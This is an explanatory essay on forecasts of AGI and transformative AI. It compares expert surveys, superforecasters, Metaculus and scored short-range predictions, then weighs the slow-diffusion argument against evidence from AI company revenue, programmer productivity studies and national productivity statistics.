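The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts from industry, universities and policy every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, and the early forecasts of its 339 experts. The median expert thought that by 2030, AI would use 7% of American electricity, about seven times its share at the time, and assist in 18% of working hours, about four times the share at the time.

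*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the median date for AGI was 2050 in LEAP's eighth wave, held in April and May 2026. For this forecast, AGI meant AI that outperforms experts in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

This is three years later than the 2023 AI Impacts median for HLMI, although HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. LEAP's standard is stricter in one respect, because it compares AI with top experts, but that seems unlikely to outweigh two and a half years of rapid progress. More likely, the two groups hold different views, which is a reason to compare each group only with its own earlier answers. The panel also answered before the summer's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

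At the other extreme, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027". Benaich publishes predictions each year and grades them the next. Lee reports that two of last year's ten came true, five partly did and three failed. But the report does not define AGI, and Lee asks how anyone could grade this prediction a year from now.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit and update probabilities, have changed their minds more than the surveyed researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that these forecasters once expected AGI in 50 years, but as of 2025 expected it in about five, or roughly 2030, even on questions that require robotics.

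Metaculus states in advance what would settle each question. Its stricter AGI question requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine, assemble a complicated model car, score highly on exams across many subjects and solve interview-style programming problems. The weaker question requires no robotics and includes an old video game and tests of reading and school mathematics. Current models do very well on written exams, so the date for the stricter question now depends a lot on the model car and on somebody organising the Turing test. Neither question has an economic condition, so the forecast dates are not dates for transformative AI.

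### Whether any survey separates steady progress from a jump

None of these surveys separates respondents who expect incremental progress from those who expect a jump, or asks for dates conditional on either, so they cannot show directly whether people who rule out a jump expect transformative AI later. A few results offer indirect evidence.

One set of forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The participants predicted how computing prices, spending on training and the efficiency of algorithms would change. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts those predictions into an Epoch AI model that assumes scaling up present methods will eventually be enough to produce transformative AI.

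| Group | Median date from the model | Chance by 2070, from the model | Chance by 2070, when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |
| Experts | 2052 | 65% | 16% |

The superforecasters' own expectations of steady growth implied that transformative AI was 14 times as likely by 2070 as they said it was. Some may not have worked out what followed from their predictions. Others may have rejected the assumption that scaling is enough. In that case, their forecasts were consistent, and they expected a long wait mainly because they thought steady progress alone would never produce transformative AI, rather than because they thought progress would be slow.

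LEAP's experts also considered "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, while in the slow one it remains a useful assistant. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A reader objected that this misreports the question, which asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. The scenarios describe how far AI will have advanced by 2030, so even the rapid one could result from smooth progress with a short doubling time.

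In a pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that the next few years would compress progress like that from 2018 to 2024 into two years, a threefold speedup. Superforecasters gave 8%. Their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so they considered a threefold speedup unlikely even with AI that could do much of a researcher's job. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic makes those odds look low, though it does not refute them.

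*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in AI Impacts' first survey, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. A straight line between these answers reaches 50% after 16 years, which would be the early 2060s for someone who expects HLMI in 2047. This is only a rough inference, because it combines answers from different years, but it suggests that the typical respondent expected a gradual transition even after machines could do everything.

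Half of the researchers in that first survey thought it unlikely or quite unlikely that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports a median answer of "about even chance". Researchers as a group had come to take an explosion a little more seriously, but their median date for HLMI had moved by only one year. The published medians do not show whether those who believed in an explosion gave earlier dates.

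A survey that made people choose between steady progress and a jump might also force them to misstate their views, because some researchers expect steady progress followed by a possible jump. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers described AI that first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research under human direction and finally runs whole research cycles. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence, although they differed widely about when it would happen and how quickly.

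### Eighteen months of forecasts

By October 2026, enough short-range forecasts had come due for Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, to compare them with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

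| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
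| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but his forecasts for the first two tests were still too low. His forecast for time horizons, six hours by the end of 2026, was better. His median forecast for revenue, $225 billion, may have been too high.

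Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, AGI "in two years" would mean AGI in two to six years. It may not apply, since a company can see its next model in testing but not the one after that.

These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. Several of the questions also measure how quickly AI improved at mathematics and programming, so one surprise could have produced most of the errors. People have also erred in the other direction, as Greenblatt did about METR's time horizon in 2025.

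### Where the forecasts went wrong

Todd attributes his early errors to underestimating a trend he already knew about. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose six points a year before reasoning models and 14 afterwards, so a forecast halfway between the two would be ten points a year. If the faster trend holds from March 2025 to December 2026, that forecast will end up seven points too low, which is six months of progress at the faster rate.

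He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test scored in percentages. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A model that starts at 2% and doubles its score every six months reaches 32% after two years, but someone who saw the first doubling and expected two more percentage points every six months would predict 10%. The doubling has to slow down as the score approaches 100%, but by then the forecast is already much too low.

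Neither of these errors involved missing a breakthrough. Todd argued in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep delivering gains through 2028. So far they have, and progress has been faster than he expected.

Forecasts about mathematics failed in a different way. The AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one of these problems by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between AI's performance on difficult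 problems with known answers and on problems that require an original idea. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. So a barrier that many experts believed in turned out to be weak, at least in a field where a computer can check the proof. This is some reason to doubt other supposed barriers, but a weaker reason to doubt those that involve learning on the job or judging work that has no correct answer.

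### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's predictions cover a wider range of work. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions as of August 13 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from AI models.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Achieved? | Task with a 20% chance | Achieved? |
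|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not yet |
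| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The outcome of the forecast about the mathematics paper is ambiguous. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra thinks AI progress has exceeded the forecast in spirit.

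She estimates that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The count alone gives only weak support for this. Her probabilities imply five successes out of ten by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if successes came evenly through the year. By mid-August she had seen three, with two more in doubt. Her estimate rests more on how decisively AI beat her expectations in mathematics and how close it seemed to succeeding at some of the other tasks.

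The differences between the areas are more informative than the total. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on track. She says AI was clearly far from being able to organise the wedding, despite the obvious market for it, and expects poor reliability and judgement would cause trouble in a project of that size. She also chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. A random sample of people's work would probably have included more tasks like planning a wedding and fewer like solving olympiad problems.

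### From test scores to social effects

Forecasters who greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics were right about the economy. According to Todd, most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Predicting test scores requires a good estimate of how fast models improve at well-defined tasks. Predicting an economic transformation also requires knowing how quickly firms will reorganise and which tasks will hold back the rest, and accurate forecasts of FrontierMath scores are no evidence that a forecaster knows either.

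The panel underestimated the use of AI at work, but by much less than it underestimated progress in mathematics. The experts could therefore be badly wrong about capabilities and still be nearly right about adoption. If LEAP's share of working hours is comparable with Todd's share of tasks, a rise from 5.7% at the end of 2025 to 18% at the end of 2030 is growth of about 26% a year, while a time horizon that doubles every four months grows by 700% a year.

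*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of American adults with those of Anthropic's staff. 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect jobs. Anthropic's staff have better information about AI's future capabilities, but they also have a stake in the answer, and their jobs suit AI unusually well. Neither group has a track record of predicting AI's effect on jobs.

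Forecasts of AGI in 2050 cannot be scored yet, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to calibrate its methods. Errors in short-range forecasts suggest that LEAP's date is too late, but the size of the correction depends on which error applies. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take more than four years to reach a level they nearly reached in 13 months. Shortening the 24 years to LEAP's median date by a factor of four would put AGI around 2032. Using Cotra's 30% to 50% instead would put it between 2042 and 2045. If the remaining obstacles are more like organising a wedding, where progress has roughly matched Cotra's expectations, there is little reason to move the date.

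## Evidence from workplaces and the economy

AI's abilities and its economic effects develop at different speeds, so forecasters could badly underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right about the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest explanation of this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, but they call this their median expectation and give no probabilities.

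### The argument for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its economic effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and firms start using the products. The last stage is diffusion, in which organisations, laws and habits change enough for the economy to benefit. Narayanan gives an example of each stage, what slows it down and a way to measure it in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference.

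| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Products that are capable but unreliable | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning time, safety concerns | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

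Benchmarks measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think the easier a task is to score, the less it usually resembles professional work.

A product also has to be reliable. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote from July 2026, describes tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

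Narayanan's group includes consistency among its measures of reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a firm could hand those tasks over to it. Or it might fail at random on 30% of attempts at any task, in which case it would succeed ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. None of the agent benchmarks the group examined distinguished between these cases. If a firm needed 95% reliability and its agent was at 70%, a gain of five to ten points every two years would take five to ten years to close the gap.

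AI may also have to learn some jobs by doing them. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed field trials over about two decades. Much of the knowledge in a firm is unwritten, so a model cannot learn it from documents. If most work resembles driving more than chess, developers can improve each product only after enough people have used the previous version.

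Firms then have to reorganise around the product, and regulators may have to change the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome some of this delay because they want people to stay in control of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Their essay both predicts and recommends a slower path, so the date they predict depends partly on whether firms and governments take such advice.

### The precedent of electrification

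Four slow stages could still take only a few years in total. People expect them to take decades largely because of historical precedents, above all the electrification of American factories.

*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) summarises the economist Paul David's 1990 study of this delay. Edison's first central generating stations opened around 1881. By 1900, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures reached about half only in the 1920s. Electricity began to raise productivity growth noticeably in the same decade, about 40 years after the first stations opened.

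Factory owners had a good reason to delay switching to electricity: their buildings and machines suited water or steam power and still worked, so replacing them would have lost money. Many owners who did buy an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the rest of the old system for distributing power. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them build lighter, single-storey factories and lay them out to suit the work. Architects and engineers also needed years of experience in many industries to work out the details.

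Steam took even longer to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the productivity gains came only after 1830, about 60 years later, because the industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to matter (reported in IMF, 2025). Computers took less time, about 25 years from Intel's first microprocessor to the productivity boom of the 1990s.

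Each of these lags is roughly two-thirds of the one before. If AI continued the pattern, its lag would be about 16 years, and the gains would arrive around 2038, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. A lag as long as electricity's would put them in the early 2060s. But the pattern depends on the starting dates chosen. Businesses were already buying computers in the 1950s, and if we count from then, computing's lag is about as long as electricity's. The precedents therefore support a delay of decades, but they are weaker evidence for its exact length.

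### Whether the late date depends on steady progress

In the keynote, Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. The late date therefore depends on a condition close to the premise of incremental improvement. Earlier technologies are a reasonable guide to how fast AI will change the economy while it advances by steps, but they might be a poor guide after a sudden break. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they were more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement.

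Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even after one, he would expect a long wait, because the main obstacles are outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, however quickly an AI designs it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis.

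On this view, the delay comes from slow diffusion rather than incremental progress, and diffusion would probably be slow even after a jump in the technology. The incremental premise mainly makes it safer to rely on the historical comparison.

Narayanan thinks that even if models stopped improving, firms would keep removing the obstacles and economically transformative AI would arrive over a couple of decades, which means roughly the mid-2040s. He also describes AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is Karnofsky's standard. In the best-known case for slow change, economic transformation therefore comes somewhat earlier than 2050, the LEAP panel's median date for AGI.

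A weakness of the condition about a discontinuity is that AI research could be automated gradually. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled while people still direct the work. If that continued, people might rely on the historical comparison for too long, because there might be no obvious moment when it stopped applying.

### Why AI might spread faster

A company can offer a new AI model to everyone with an internet connection on the day it is ready, whereas electrifying a factory meant constructing buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor think this instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to learn new habits and organisations take even longer to change. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

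The same example also shows that a barrier can disappear quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that automatically chose the right model, the use of reasoning models rose sharply. Better product design was enough to bring about the change without users spending years learning about these models, and a company can improve its product design as fast as it can release a model.

A related reply is that people have adopted AI unusually fast. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and most people used AI so little that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *Lab vs. Life*, citing the essay, reports that AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

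Newer figures make that less likely. If AI use at work kept growing by about 26% a year, the rate implied by the LEAP panel's forecast for 2030, it would go from 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025 to half of all work in a little over nine years, by about 2035. Electric motors took some 20 years to go from under 5% to half of factory power. AI would therefore spread about twice as fast, but the comparison favors AI because a motor supplied all the power for its machine, while an hour of "assisted" work might involve a single question to a chatbot.

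More capable AI might also be easier for firms to adopt. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI could adapt to a job as it is, whereas firms had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. An agent that can read a company's files, learn its procedures and write the connecting software would remove much of the work that slows adoption now. It could not run a clinical trial in a week or change a law, but much office work does not depend on clinical trials or legal changes.

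Old firms might not have to change if new ones replaced them. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Uber, which ignored taxi laws and grew while others followed them. Replacement would be faster than retraining every established company, but it works best where a newcomer can enter cheaply. Starting a software firm is much easier than starting a hospital, a bank or an electricity grid.

### AI company revenue

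Revenue is a better guide to serious use than the number of account holders. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text and other data its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so it earns more when customers give the models more work.

Measured by revenue, adoption has been very fast. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. At an annual rate, that is about $68 billion, which is still equal to only about 0.2% of American output, and some of it comes from customers in other countries.

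Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed sharply in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose by about 47% over the previous quarter, after rising by about 144% the quarter before. The increase was also smaller in dollars, at about $5.4 billion compared with nearly $7 billion. These figures come from Anthropic's November 2 amended filing for its planned share sale.

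Forecasts based on a few months of such data can be badly wrong. Each row of this table extends one pattern in Anthropic's revenue to the third quarter of 2027.

| Pattern that continues | Revenue in the third quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|
| The latest quarterly increase of $5.4 billion | $39 billion |
| The latest quarterly growth of 47% | $79 billion |
| The growth of the past year, about 12-fold | $208 billion |
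| The second quarter's growth of 144% | About $600 billion |

The highest figure is about 15 times the lowest. A forecast that extended the second quarter's growth by one quarter would have predicted $28 billion for the third quarter and been off by $11 billion.

Revenue growth can slow even when growth in use does not. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%, still down sharply from 144%. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. It says the expensive capacity it bought under short-term contracts was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

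Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, this would be about $90 billion a year, more than the company's current annualized revenue. The commitments show that Anthropic expects far more demand, and investors may lose a great deal if it is wrong.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what customers gain. A firm may pay for AI that saves it ten times the cost, or for an experiment that it abandons the next year. To measure the gain, researchers have to look at what people produce with AI, and the best data is on programmers.

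### One company that doubled its programmers' output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the target of using AI to double their completed "pull requests" within 12 months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting. The company paid for AI tools without limiting how much anyone used them.

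The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after the person started using AI. To remove company-wide trends, they subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same.

Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with further use. With the strictest adjustment for company-wide trends, the gain from AI was about 1.5-fold. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, and the company did not reverse a larger share of them.

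This is strong evidence that AI can raise programmers' output, but the size of the increase is less certain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. A public target may also have encouraged people to produce more pull requests whether or not the company needed them. He and colleagues regard the result as an upper limit for the industry, since few firms are so well prepared.

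The study supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because its results fit the idea that learning takes time even when a much better tool is available. Gains grew with experience and were not clearly larger after any of the three major model releases during the study. The results cannot rule out an effect of better models, because the company's records do not show which model each person used.

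The gains were also larger in codebases the company had started since 2022, and barely present in old ones. Electricity similarly helped factories most when their buildings were designed for it. Software firms can replace old code faster than factory owners could replace buildings, and faster than hospitals and courts can reorganize. This company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines in just over two years, so newer code can soon make up a large share of the total.

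Reviewing became the bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews soon covered more of them than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, which also includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If so, even instant coding could raise output to at most 1.5 times its old level. The company's raw count exceeded this limit, which may be partly because machines took over some of the reviewing. It will take longer to find out whether the software is as safe and useful as before.

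### From more code to more useful software

Code changes are only an early step towards the working products a company needs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied AI's effects on later steps too. They combined the public work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use. They then matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not, and compared their work afterwards.

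Coding activity rose with each generation of tools, by a cumulative 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But, as MIT Sloan reports, much less of the gain reached later stages.

| Measure | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up by as much as 180% |
| Software projects | Up 50% |
| Software releases | Up 30% |
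| App downloads and user reviews | No corresponding rise |

The last row comes from data on four app marketplaces, which gained a moderate number of new apps without a rise in total use. People have limited time for apps, so new ones may compete for the same users. Download counts would also exclude software that firms build for their own staff, which could be very valuable.

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling gains by human bottlenecks. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their idea, in which AI-assisted coding *A* and the remaining human work *H* matter equally, makes output

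(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Coding and human work both start at 1. If coding rises to 2.8, as it did with agents that work on their own, and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%, so better coding models would add almost nothing more. But if human work also doubled, output would be about 2.3 times its starting level.

The same bottleneck can therefore lead to decades of modest gains or to rapid change. While AI improves only at coding, most of its progress doesn't show up in the final output. If it also learned to decide what to build and to test the results, output could rise quickly without an unusual jump in model capability. Whether that happens depends on how fast AI improves at the messy work that benchmarks measure badly.

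*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an earlier study published in *Science*, also found a large gap between AI's share of the code and its effect on output. The study used a program that recognises AI-written code to examine more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but it raised the quarterly output of code by only 3.6%. Most of the AI's code apparently replaced code that people would have written anyway.

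The effect is far smaller than the one Demirer and colleagues found, partly because this estimate covers a whole population with uneven use of AI, while theirs covers people who had adopted particular tools. Both studies support the view that a large share of code written by AI does not imply an equally large gain in productivity, a warning Narayanan has also given about AI companies' internal figures.

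### What productivity statistics show

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. AI companies had multiplied their revenue, but that is hard to see in this figure.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the contrast. Narayanan reports an estimate that using AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. This implies that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI. The table applies the same calculation to wider use and to a case where AI doubles what people do in an hour. In each row, firms take five years to reach the gain.

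| Share of work done with AI | Gain during that work | Total rise in productivity | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7%, the figure for late 2025 | 25% | 1.4% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 18%, the LEAP forecast for 2030 | 25% | 4.5% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 2.4 points |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 8.4 points |

The effects in the first two rows would be easy to miss in the national figures. Very good models could still have effects this small, because the calculation depends on how much people use AI and how much they gain from it. Growth in the third row would approach the 4.5% to 7.5% annual growth in output per worker that the economists' definition of transformative AI implies, and growth in the fourth row would exceed it.

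The 2.1% figure is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the American economy, but much weaker evidence about when it will. It could understate what firms have gained so far. Pethokoukis notes that a new technology may at first seem to lower productivity growth, because firms spend money and staff time on it before their output rises. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and a productivity boom followed in the 1990s.

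### Figures that would show a transformation

Productivity growth above 4.5% a year for two or three years, outside a recovery from recession, would be strong evidence that a transformation had begun by the economists' standard. The growth should appear in health care, construction and other large industries as well as in software. Fast growth in total output would be weaker evidence on its own, because building data centres adds to output even if nobody benefits much from the AI inside them.

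Employment data are harder to interpret. If AI doubles what each worker produces and customers want twice as much, employers need the same number of workers. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected deep learning to surpass them within five years. Employment of translators has been roughly stable, although AI nearly matched human translators almost a decade ago. A stable number of jobs does not show that AI cannot do the work, and a fall in one occupation may only mean that demand for its product did not grow as fast as productivity.

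A clearer sign would be rising output and falling hours in many occupations at once. If AI took over half the work in today's occupations within ten years and demand for that work stayed the same, hours in those occupations would fall by about 7% a year. That yearly fall is slightly larger than the fall in American employment over the whole slump of 2008 to 2010. Total employment might still hold up if people moved into new kinds of work, so the evidence would have to come from figures for each occupation.

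Such figures would arrive late, and they would arrive latest if the change was slow. Productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons unrelated to AI. If these variations are typically *s* percentage points, and AI raises the trend by *d* points, the number of years needed to tell the two apart is roughly

(2*s* / *d*)².

With *s* at 1.2, it would take about 23 years to detect a rise of half a point, about six years to detect a rise of one point, and less than a year to detect a rise of three points. Governments also revise their first estimates, and a recession or a pandemic could hide the change for longer.

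If AI began adding one percentage point to firms' annual growth in 2030, economists might not be sure of the effect until about 2036. If it added three points from the start of 2030, they would probably know by early 2031, when the figures for the first full year came out. But firms would have bought the AI and reorganised their work before then, and the models would have had the necessary abilities even earlier.
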